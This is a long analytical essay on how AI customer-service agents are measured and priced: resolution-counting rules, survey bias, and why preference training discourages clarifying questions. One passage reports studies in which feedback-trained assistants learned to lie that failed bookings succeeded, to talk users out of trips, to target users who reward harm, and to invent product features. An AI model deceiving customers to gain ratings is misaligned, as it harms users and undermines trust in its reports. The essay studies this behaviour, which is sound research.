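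In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a Salesforce executive told Martin how Help Agent counts resolutions. A conversation is resolved if it has at least two turns, doesn't end with explicitly negative feedback, and the customer either doesn't go on to a person or leaves explicitly positive feedback. If the customer goes silent after two turns and the session expires, the conversation therefore counts as resolved. Salesforce advertises that there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but the rules can't detect unhappiness that the customer doesn't express. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the executive replied that Salesforce can't see why customers leave. The rules also make no exception for a conversation that ends with a question from the agent, although one that ends after the first exchange may count as abandoned.

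Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has sorted conversations into three tiers. An "assisted escalation" ends with a person, a "contained resolution" ends with the AI agent, and a "verified resolution" must also pass a language model's review after 72 hours of silence. Only verified resolutions count against the client's prepaid allowance. Zendesk doesn't publish the tier prices, but its listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud marketplace, shows a price of $1.50 per automated resolution.

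Zendesk (2026) stresses that the checking model is separate from the agent. But the model still belongs to Zendesk, which bills the clients, so they have reason to check its decisions. Zendesk lets them see the tier and the reason for each conversation. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar test: the agent must give a complete answer, and a model must classify the conversation as resolved. Atlassian doesn't yet charge for its agent.

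Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes another approach, in which Sierra agrees with each client on what counts as an outcome, such as a resolved conversation or a cancellation the agent prevented. Sierra usually charges nothing when a case goes to a person.

A fixed waiting period can't catch every failure. If an agent promises a refund within five working days, even Zendesk's 72 hours will run out before the customer knows whether the money has arrived.

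### One hundred conversations

Suppose an AI agent has 100 conversations. It solves 50 problems, 20 customers give up in frustration without writing again, and 30 go on to speak to a person. Deflection, containment and assumed resolution are all 70 percent. Confirmed resolution is at most 50 percent, and is 10 percent if one in five satisfied customers confirms that the problem was solved. A perfect judge would give a rate of 50 percent, and one that wrongly counted half of the abandoned conversations as resolved would give 60 percent.

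Published rates are therefore hard to interpret. Verdict's *Salesforce to acquire Fin for $3.6bn to expand AI agent services* puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76 percent. Fin's definition includes assumed resolutions, so the share of problems it solved could be close to 76 percent or well below it. Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 70 percent of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site.

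The share of silent customers whose problem was solved depends on how often satisfied customers confirm the solution. Suppose 50 customers have their problem solved and 20 others leave silently with theirs unsolved. If 10 of the 50 confirm, 60 customers leave silently, and 40 of them (two-thirds) have had their problem solved. If 40 confirm, 30 leave silently, and 10 of them (one-third) have had it solved. A company could estimate this share for its own customers by following up on a random sample of silent conversations.

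An assumed resolution rate can also rise because help has become harder to get. If 30 of 100 customers ask for a person, the rate is 70 percent. If the company then hides the button for reaching a person and 10 of those 30 give up, the rate rises to 80 percent. The agent hasn't solved any more problems, but its vendor, which charges $0.99 per resolution, earns another $9.90.

The same rule can make a clarifying question less profitable than a guess. Suppose 100 customers send vague messages, and the agent's best guess would be right for 50 of them. Of those who get a wrong answer, half leave silently and half ask for a person. Under Fin's rule, guessing produces 75 resolutions, 25 of them false. If the agent asks first, suppose 20 customers don't reply, which doesn't count as a resolution, and the agent solves 68 of the remaining 80 problems. Six of the 12 customers it fails leave silently,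 so the total is 74 resolutions, six of them false.

In this invented example, asking solves 18 more problems than guessing but earns the vendor 99 cents less. If the vendor could charge only for problems it had solved, asking would earn 36 percent more than guessing. Vendors also want clients to renew their contracts, which gives them another reason to solve problems. Charging for answers that don't solve the problem distorts the vendor's incentives. Fin's decision not to charge for unanswered questions is sensible, since the customer got no help.

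### Other ways to pay

Charging for each conversation gives the vendor even less reason to solve problems. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists prices of $2 per conversation and $2 per Help Agent resolution. For the first 100 conversations above, the client would pay $200 by conversation, or $4 per solved problem. It would pay $140 under Help Agent's rules, or $2.80 per solved problem, if no customer who gave up left negative feedback and none who went on to a person left positive feedback. That includes $40 for the customers who gave up, but nothing for the 30 who needed a person. A vendor that charges by conversation also earns more when a customer has to start a new one.

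Salesforce has tried several of these models. It first charged per conversation, then moved to a mix of licences and usage charges, and later introduced a price per resolution, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*.

Usage charges can also discourage diagnostic work. Under Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026), an ordinary agent action uses 20 credits, which cost 10 cents at list price. A client that pays per action saves money if its agent cancels an order without looking it up first. A Help Agent resolution costs 400 credits however many actions it takes, so a client that pays per resolution saves nothing by skipping the look-up.

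Sierra criticises the older practice of charging for each human agent who uses the software. A vendor paid that way loses income if its AI agent reduces the number of people its client employs.

If vendors charged only for confirmed resolutions, companies would not pay for customers who left frustrated, but vendors would also go unpaid for many problems they had solved, because people often close a chat once they have what they need. The agent might also pester customers to confirm. Rules based on silence are easy to apply, and the Salesforce executive defended them as a way to minimise disputes.

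Of the published definitions, Zendesk's verified resolution comes closest to charging for solved problems, if its judge is usually right. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* likewise argues that paying for verified resolutions ties the price more closely to the result the client wants. But Zendesk deducts nothing from a client's allowance when the AI agent gathers the right details and passes a difficult case to a person. Fin charges $0.99 for this if the client has set up the procedure to end in a handover, so the vendor gets some reward for useful questions even when the AI agent can't resolve the case.

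### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

On 27 February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna (2024) announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company also reported that customers finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11, that they were as satisfied as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent.

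The share of chats that an assistant handles doesn't show how many problems it solved, and the shorter time could partly reflect easier questions. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence because it depends on what customers did afterwards, although repeat inquiries would also fall if customers gave up.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered quality and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian account of the interview, describes a pilot in which support staff, only two at the time, worked remotely and logged in as needed. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that by July 2026 Klarna had resumed hiring people for complex cases.

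Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that in February 2026 Siemiatkowski still expected the company's total workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, largely because of AI. He gave no figures with his remarks on quality, so they don't show that the 2024 numbers were wrong. The assistant may have handled routine questions well while people with harder problems got worse service.

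The Commonwealth Bank of Australia relied on a similar count when it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank estimated that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. But the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime, and team leaders answering phones.

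The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. The bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank also conceded workloads had increased. The bot may really have answered 2,000 calls a week while other demand grew, or some of its callers may have phoned again. A count of deflected calls can't distinguish between these explanations, and the bank could not have safely cut the jobs in either case.

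### Calls to public agencies

Public agencies face the same problem when they count calls that a bot answers. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) examined the phone line of the US agency that pays pensions and disability benefits. The agency had been counting each automated response as a separate call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office location counted twice. In April 2025, it began counting each call once.

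The agency served 68 million callers in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 65 percent more than a year earlier. Over the same period, calls handled by automation rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million, enough to account for the whole increase. The inspectors found the 2025 data accurate but didn't check the 2024 figures, which came from a different phone system.

Even an accurate count doesn't show that the bot helped. The agency classes a call as abandoned in the automated system if the caller hangs up without giving a response or completing a task, so someone who answers one prompt, gets an irrelevant reply and hangs up seems to count as served. KFF Health News describes a caller with an unusual question who got a series of canned answers before the bot transferred him to a person. If he had hung up earlier, the agency might have counted his call as a success.

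The agency also reports that 87 percent of callers who answered a survey question said it had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who dealt only with the bot don't get that survey, so the figure doesn't cover the 35 million calls that automation handled.

The IRS, the US tax agency, has had a related problem. It reported an 88 percent "level of service" on its main phone lines in the 2024 filing season. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objects in *Improve Taxpayer Access to Telephone and In-Person Assistance* that this figure included callers who wanted a person but got an automated response. The IRS has since replaced the measure, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service describes the new one as the old one plus live chats, so it may still count those callers. The Tax Policy Center asks in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?* how the agency's newer measures will treat callers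 who get the automated response, including those who then try to reach a person.

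## Why do ratings of a single reply favour answering over asking?

A resolution rate is measured after a conversation ends, but the ratings that shape many AI agents' behaviour are given to single replies, often before anyone can see what follows. These ratings put clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because a question helps only after the customer has answered it and the agent has used the answer.

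### From ratings to behaviour

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, who may be people or another language model, see a conversation and two possible next replies and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores any reply by how much raters would probably like it, and then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring replies. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected replies. A support company usually builds its agent on a model that has already had this kind of training, so ratings of general chat can affect how the agent treats the company's customers.

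Suppose the raters see "Please cancel my order" and two replies. One is "I've cancelled your order, and your refund will arrive within three days." The other is "I can cancel it now, but did something go wrong that I could fix?" The first reply looks complete, while the second hasn't done anything for the customer yet. The raters can't know that the customer still wants the boots they ordered.

Reward models usually turn choices into scores with this formula:

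> chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 70 percent of raters prefer the immediate cancellation, its score is 0.85 higher than the question's. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the agent's original behaviour. If the agent originally chose each reply half the time, the best policy asks in 30 percent of conversations when β is 1, the same share as the raters who preferred the question. When β is 0.1, a commonly used value, it asks in fewer than one in 4,000. Real training stops short of this extreme, but it can still make the agent choose one reply almost every time when only a modest majority of raters prefer it.

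Raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten of the people who compared pairs of replies judged the same pairs again three days later, and they preferred the same reply in only 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Averaging thousands of ratings tends to cancel out random inconsistency, but not a shared tendency to prefer the reply that looks finished.

The reward model can also introduce errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a case where most human evaluators preferred a reply with specific technical details, while the models trained to predict preferences picked one with broad, superficial information. An agent trained on such scores might respond to "I'd like to return the shoes" with a general account of the returns policy instead of asking which pair. In the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, 45 percent of the AI assistants' messages gave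 more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5 percent of messages from people playing an assistant.

### Signs of the bias in training data

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* examined UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-generated preferences, for a bias against questions. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred replies and 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. The count included every kind of question, so it is only indirect evidence about clarifying questions, and some of the rejected questions may have been poor ones.

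The researchers then trained a small model on these preferences and had it play the supporter in emotional-support conversations. The longer they trained it, the less the timing of its clarifying questions matched that of human supporters. But clarifying questions made up only about 0.5 percent of its messages before training and 0.9 percent after, with margins of error nearly as large as the figures themselves. Follow-up questions, which ask for more information without clearing up a misunderstanding, fell from 20 to 16 percent of messages. The experiment therefore supports the idea that preference training makes a model worse at asking, but doesn't show that it makes clarifying questions rarer.

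*Knowing but Not Showing* likewise points to reward signals to explain why models don't ask about ambiguities they recognise, and it proposes better rewards as a next step. Several groups have now changed the rewards to see whether the behaviour changes, which is a stronger test than looking for patterns in old data.

### Judging a reply by what follows it

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) have raters judge a reply after seeing where it leads. If a candidate reply is a question, the user answers it and the model replies again before the user judges the result. Several users who meant different things by the same words judge each candidate, and the candidate that gives the most users what they wanted wins. Ties go to the direct answer, so a question wins only if the extra turn gives more users what they wanted.

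Suppose ten customers ask to cancel an order for boots, six because they no longer want them and four because the address is wrong. Cancelling at once gives six what they wanted, while asking first gives it to all ten if they all answer, so asking does better. If all ten simply wanted to cancel, the two replies would do equally well and the agent would learn to cancel without asking.

The experiments used short factual questions, and language models simulated the users. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models to always ask a clarifying question before answering. They compared two ways of ranking the candidate clarifying questions. The first used a reward model built from 3.8 million preferences between single replies, and the second used the results of the finished exchange.

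| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no ranking of questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked as single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by results | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The scores, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched what the users wanted. Ranking questions as single replies helped one model and made little difference to the other two, while ranking them by results helped all three. Since all the models in the last three rows asked every time, the comparison shows that single-reply ratings are a poor way to tell useful questions from useless ones. It doesn't measure how much raters prefer answers to questions, and Zhang and colleagues present that preference as a conjecture.

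They also trained models that could choose whether to ask. These models asked in 56 to 61 percent of cases and scored between 24.3 and 29.1, better than answering directly but worse than always asking. The Llama 2 version made the right decision about answering directly 61.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for random decisions.

Asking improved the score even for questions with only one correct answer. The researchers threw out simulated users' replies that stated the answer. But these users knew the answers, so their remaining replies may still have contained hints that a real person looking for the information couldn't give. Support customers sometimes know the missing information and sometimes don't. The boots customer knows that she wants the boots, but the customer whose films won't play doesn't know that her card has expired.

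Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look several turns ahead. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation from each candidate reply, and the reply's reward is an average over these possible conversations:

> reward = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

The measure of task success depends on the task; for a program, it is whether the finished code passes its tests. The length penalty rises with the amount of text the user reads and writes, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

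In one example, which reply is preferred depends on how the replies are rated. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code that also removes common words and converts everything to lower case, which the user never requested. The other reply asks about these choices first. A helpfulness rating favours the code because it looks more finished. A score for immediate task success gives both replies zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. A reward based on future turns strongly favours the question.

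Wu and colleagues then tested the approach with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 percent. People also spent less time with the trained model than with the original model when it was instructed to ask questions, which led it to ask many unnecessary ones. But everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show how people with a simple request would have felt about being asked a question.

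The trained model also asked more when there was no need. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent for the original model, and on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. If one request in ten were ambiguous, both models would ask about five needless questions for every useful one. Training on programming tasks had made the model ask much more often without making it much more selective.

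### Rewarding what a question recovers

M R and colleagues studied an image-generation assistant that helped people recreate pictures, and rewarded it only for the information its questions brought in. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid one to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in its final version.

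Training made the assistant better at asking about hidden details, but not at guessing them. When it could ask one question for each detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28 to 78 percent. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14 percent with or without training.

The trained assistant also did better in the 456 sessions with people, with fewer questions and in less time. Its questions increased the similarity between picture and original about twice as much as the untrained assistant's, although both increases were small. The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions.

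The participants decided when to stop, so this part of the study tested what to ask but not when to ask. In tests with simulated users, the trained assistants decided when to stop. They tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask a fixed number of questions.

A good result after a question doesn't prove that the question helped, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. To account for this, *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a conversation several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal. The agent asks a particular question in some runs and proceeds as it normally would in others. The difference between the average results estimates the question's value of information for that agent, rather than for an ideal one.

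Suppose the agent gets the boots order right in nine runs out of ten if it asks about the address, and in six out of ten if it doesn't. The question is worth the difference, 0.3. If the agent later learns to check the customer's account for a new address, it may get nine out of ten right without asking, which would make the question worth nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the values of questions again as the agent improves. A second program learns to predict these values, and the agent asks the user a question when the question's predicted value is above zero.

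With a small model, this method had the highest average score in all ten settings tested, including simulated customer service. Its largest gain over the best alternative was 13.2 percentage points, on a travel-planning task. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a check that needs no second set of conversations. The check removes the user's reply from the record and measures how much worse a fixed model becomes at predicting the correct result.

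All these methods require information about what the user wanted. Researchers can write that into a simulated user, but a company's old transcripts seldom contain it. The boots customer's transcript, for instance, never mentions the address. Simulated customers also have to behave enough like real ones for the lessons to apply to real support conversations.

### Ratings that come before the outcome

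Someone who rates a whole conversation may still not know how things turned out. To find out how much this matters, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants in two ways. In the simulated shop, a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products whose features only the assistant could see. A language model playing the customer rated one assistant's service straight after the conversation and the other's after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

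As training with immediate ratings went on, customers' satisfaction rose but their decisions got worse. In one conversation, the assistant trained this way claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the assistant trained with hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

Then 200 people used the assistants, choosing what to ask about and receiving replies the models had written in advance. They rated the service twice, once before and once after they learned how their purchase had turned out.

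| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement had a value of −1, and buying nothing had a value of 0. Buying a suitable product had a higher value the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer the second assistant.

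Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a customer who rates the service at once has to predict how well the purchase will work out, and the assistant can raise that prediction by exaggerating. It can't change a simulated outcome this way, because the program that produces the outcome doesn't use the assistant's claims about the product. The study is not direct evidence about clarifying questions, since its assistants answered questions rather than asking them, but it shows the same problem of timing. The customer who has just had her boots order cancelled would give a high rating now and perhaps a lower one after finding that her size has sold out.

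Even in hindsight, people may not know what they missed. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't find out that a suitable product had been available. A support customer would have the same difficulty if she gave up on a repair or never learned that the agent could have changed her address.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a case closer to support in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one of their four settings, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned the error. The researchers generated 12,800 starting situations for this setting, and each conversation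 lasted two turns.

The assistant learned three ways to avoid the bad rating. It falsely told users that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk them out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never tried to book, for example by requesting more information. Those requests look like diagnostic work in a transcript, although the answers could not have fixed the booking. Rating the complete conversation wouldn't have helped, because users would discover that the booking had failed only when they tried to travel.

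Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users more subtly, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a separate setting with therapy-style chats, only 2 percent of the simulated users were inclined to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved well with the rest. No real customers took part, and all the simulated booking users reacted badly when told of an error. Some real customers would rather know, but they can't reward honesty about an error they never learn of.

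### When ratings favour asking

Raters can prefer a clarifying question when they judge the whole exchange rather than a single reply. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), people compared two ways of handling 100 ambiguous questions. They could either answer a clarifying question and then get the answer that fitted, or get answers to every possible reading at once. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the full list in 33. The comparison assumed that the clarifying question would lead to the right answer, which raters can't assume when they see only the question.

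Models don't always favour answering over asking, either. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a model following written instructions asked for clarification too often on one set of factual questions, but often answered directly when the questions concerned a table and an earlier conversation. Further training made it ask mainly when a question was ambiguous. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole conversations, giving credit for useful questions and for stopping in time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the best possible score than GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model that doesn't reason at length before replying.

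Rewarding questions for their own sake creates the opposite problem. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains a model on requests from which the researchers have removed information, with these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing that is missing | −0.8 |
| Asks about at least one missing item | 0.8 |
| Asks about every missing item | 1 |
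| Ends with a correct answer | 1 |
| Ends with a wrong answer | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

These weights are reasonable when every request has a known gap. Using them on requests that are already complete would penalise an agent for simply doing what the customer wanted. The weights also reward a question most when it covers every missing item, which encourages the agent to ask several things in one message.

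*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was wrong or missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, a model declined many more of them and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. Similarly, an agent that isn't penalised for needless questions would probably ask too many. But a penalty can also be too strict. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* penalises irrelevant questions lightly at first and more heavily as the user reveals more, because a constant penalty would push models towards making assumptions.

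Rewarding a model for the amount of information in a user's answer has a different weakness. *InfoPO* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could earn this reward by repeatedly asking generic questions like "Could you tell me more?", which draw long replies that may be of no use. To check for this, the paper separates generic questions from targeted ones, which ask for a particular item such as an order ID or an email address. That division would undervalue some good support questions, such as "What went wrong with this order?", which names no particular item but could reveal the wrong address. It would also count a request for an order number as targeted even if the agent can already see the number. The paper uses these labels only to check the model's behaviour, not to train it.

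Rating a single message can still work if the rating measures the right things. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask about software tasks, scoring its questions on whether the information would affect the result and whether the user could realistically provide it. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions. Raters who see only one support message could use similar criteria. They might choose the cancellation if asked which reply they would rather receive, but they would have a reason to choose the question if asked whether its answer could change what the agent should do and whether the customer would know it.

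## How are satisfaction surveys after a support contact biased?

A satisfaction survey covers the whole contact, so unlike a rating of a single reply, it can reflect whether a clarifying question helped. But most customers ignore the survey, and those who answer often do it before they know whether the problem is solved.

### Who answers

Suppose 100 customers contact a shop and 50 of them are satisfied. If 10 percent of the satisfied customers and 4 percent of the others answer the survey, the shop gets five good ratings and two bad ones, and it reports that 71 percent of its customers are satisfied.

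*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives a formula for this error:

> true average − average of those who answer = (1 − r) × (average of those who don't answer − average of those who do)

Here r is the response rate, which is 7 percent in the example. About 48 percent of the customers who didn't respond are satisfied, so the true figure is 0.93 × (71 − 48), or about 21 points, below the reported one. The shop can't do this calculation because it doesn't know what those customers think.

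A higher response rate helps only if it brings the two groups' rates closer together. If 20 percent of satisfied customers and 8 percent of the others answered, the shop would have twice as many ratings and would still report 71 percent. The error can also go the other way. If the original rates were swapped, so that angry customers answered more often, the shop would report 29 percent.

### Estimating what silent customers think

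Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, studied a year of Samsung support chats about mobile phones, excluding very short ones. Customers had rated 16.2 percent of the remaining 166,843 chats, and 79.7 percent of those ratings were neutral or positive (at least 3 out of 5). The researchers trained a neural network on the rated chats to recognise dissatisfied customers from the words and the pauses between messages. It classified only 45.5 percent of the unrated chats as neutral or positive. Combining the actual ratings with these predictions, about 51 percent of all the chats were neutral or positive.

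The network's mistakes could account for some of this gap. In tests on rated chats, it caught 82.5 percent of dissatisfied customers, and its other results imply that it wrongly flagged about 20 percent of the rest. It may have raised more false alarms on the unrated chats. For example, a customer who is busy with something else may pause for long stretches and then skip the survey, and the network could take the pauses for dissatisfaction. If it still caught 82.5 percent of dissatisfied customers, the true share would depend on the false alarms as follows:

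| False alarms among unrated chats | Silent customers who were really dissatisfied |
|---|---|
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 40% | 34% |
| 47% | 20%, the same as among raters |

The network's false alarms would have to more than double to explain the whole gap. Three people read 100 of the unrated chats and judged whether each customer was dissatisfied. The network's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.296, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the readers were always right, the network would score about 0.62 with its earlier error rates and about 0.22 with enough false alarms to explain the whole gap. The readers often disagreed with each other, which would lower the score in either case. Even so, the network probably made more mistakes on unrated chats than on rated ones, and if most of the extra mistakes were false alarms, the real gap is smaller than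 the paper's 34 points.

Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found a gap in the same direction. Both work for Dimension Labs, whose platform scored the conversations, so they have a commercial interest in showing what surveys miss. They studied 8,880 contacts with a consumer-goods company over 30 days, either by phone or with an automated chat assistant. Customers rated 537 of them, or 6 percent. For each contact, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5 based on the transcript.

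The model's predicted scores averaged 3.62 for the rated contacts and 2.91 for the unrated ones. The 3.62 is not the average rating that customers gave. The paper's abstract gives 2.91 as the average for all contacts, but its detailed results show that this figure covers only the unrated ones. The average for all contacts is about 2.95.

On the rated chats, the model's scores were neither too high nor too low on average. About 11 percent were at least two points too low, and 10 percent were at least two points too high. For model error to explain the whole gap, the model would have to score customers who left no rating 0.71 points too low on average. This would happen if, for example, it scored about one in four of them three points too low and the rest correctly.

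Smaller errors of this kind are plausible. The model's instructions gave extra weight to how the customer felt at the end, and someone who closes a chat without saying thank you may be less likely to fill in a survey. The paper also doesn't separate chats from phone calls in its comparison, so a difference between them could explain part of the gap.

Models can also give complaints too much weight. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 read what 9,977 baseball fans had written about a game and predicted ratings about one point lower than the fans' own, on an 11-point scale. A fan who enjoyed the game may still write about the price of parking. Support customers write mostly about what has gone wrong, so a model could easily underestimate their satisfaction too, although GPT-4.1 didn't do so on average in Hong and Potteiger's rated chats.

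The two studies are probably right about the direction of the bias, since they found the same pattern in different industries with different kinds of model. Research outside customer support also points this way. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) finds that people reluctant to answer a general survey tend to be less satisfied with their lives than those who answer readily. Chicago Booth explains that an unhappy eBay buyer may stay silent because leaving negative feedback takes more effort than leaving none, and that one seller sued over negative feedback. Support customers who have given up on a company may likewise not want to spend time on its survey, though they have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

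Companies sometimes try to correct a survey by giving more weight to groups that seldom answer, such as younger customers. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) explains that this can fail, or even make the error worse, when satisfaction determines who responds. In the shop example, if satisfied customers of every age were two and a half times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, weighting by age wouldn't remove the error.

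Another common check compares people who answer early with those who answer late, assuming that late responders resemble people who never answer. France, Adams and Landers (2023), in *Worst Case Resistance Testing*, point out that this method suits postal surveys, which can take weeks to come back. A survey at the end of a chat gives a company few late answers to compare. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* also notes that researchers can't correct the bias without data from people who didn't respond. A support company would therefore need to contact a sample of customers who didn't respond and follow up until most of them answer.

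### What a rating measures

Hong and Potteiger read the 83 rated chats in which the model's and the customer's ratings differed by at least two points. In 29 of them, the customer gave a high rating although the chat had not resolved the problem. One customer was waiting for a free sample, and the assistant gave him a case number and said he should hear back within two working days. He rated the chat 5 before he could know whether anyone would reply. A later survey could have asked whether the company did.

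In another 23 chats, the assistant hadn't done what the customer wanted, but the model gave a high score because the replies were polite and fluent. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. The model predicted a 4, but the customer gave a 1. Hong and Potteiger read only the chats where the customer's score and the model's differed, so they wouldn't have found customers who also gave a high score for politeness when they hadn't got what they wanted. The customer who asked to cancel her boots would probably be one of those, with a 5 from both her and the model.

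Customers may also blame the agent for someone else's decision. If an agent explains that the returns period ended yesterday, the customer may give a low rating because of the policy, which still lowers the agent's average. Some customers do distinguish the agent from the company. In eight of the 83 chats, they gave high ratings despite a problem with the product or the company's systems, such as a verification step that didn't work.

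Adding separate questions about the agent, the product and the outcome may not solve this, because people's answers often move together. *An Examination of Whether and How Racial and Gender Biases Influence Customer Satisfaction* (Hekman, Aquino and colleagues, 2010) describes a patient survey at a large American health organisation. Its three items covered how attentive the doctor was, how thorough and competent the doctor was, and whether the patient had the opportunity to ask questions. The average correlation between the items was 0.93, and the organisation combined them into one score. Good doctors may really do well on all three, but a company that added "Did the agent understand your problem?" to its survey might also learn little beyond whether the customer was pleased.

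Individual ratings are also noisy. One of Hong and Potteiger's customers called the assistant very helpful but rated it 1, explaining that they "wanted to press something". Cohen, Lamba and Reddy (2020), in *What can be learned from satisfaction assessments?*, estimate that a bank customer's answer on a 10-point scale varies by about 2.5 points either side of their real opinion. This probably overstates the noise, because under their method any difference that the bank's customer data can't explain counts as random. Even ordinary variation makes small samples unreliable. If an agent's ratings are as spread out as Samsung's, an average of 24 ratings has a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points.

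### Letting a model fill in the survey

A company can avoid the problem of missing ratings by having a model score every conversation. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), which covers 70,000 support conversations, finds that a model's predicted satisfaction follows customers' own ratings more closely than a measure of how positive the conversation sounds does. But accuracy is a poor way to judge such a model. In this study, 91 percent of the ratings were favourable, so a program that called every conversation favourable would be right 91 percent of the time without finding any unhappy customers.

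What researchers compare the model with also matters. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, a model's labels for customers' mood matched people's labels in 87 percent of a 500-case sample. In one case where they differed, a customer asked about a promotion, "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?" The model labelled this neutral, while the human readers saw mild frustration. Such a test shows that a model labels transcripts much as human readers do, but those readers may also be wrong about how the customer felt.

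Hong and Potteiger's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with customers' ratings. This rose to 0.914 when they left out chats where the predicted and actual ratings differed greatly, but leaving out the worst mistakes would improve any model's results. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the model could identify those chats itself. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) recommends using predicted and actual ratings side by side, because a customer who gives a high score but describes a bad experience may be less loyal than the score suggests.

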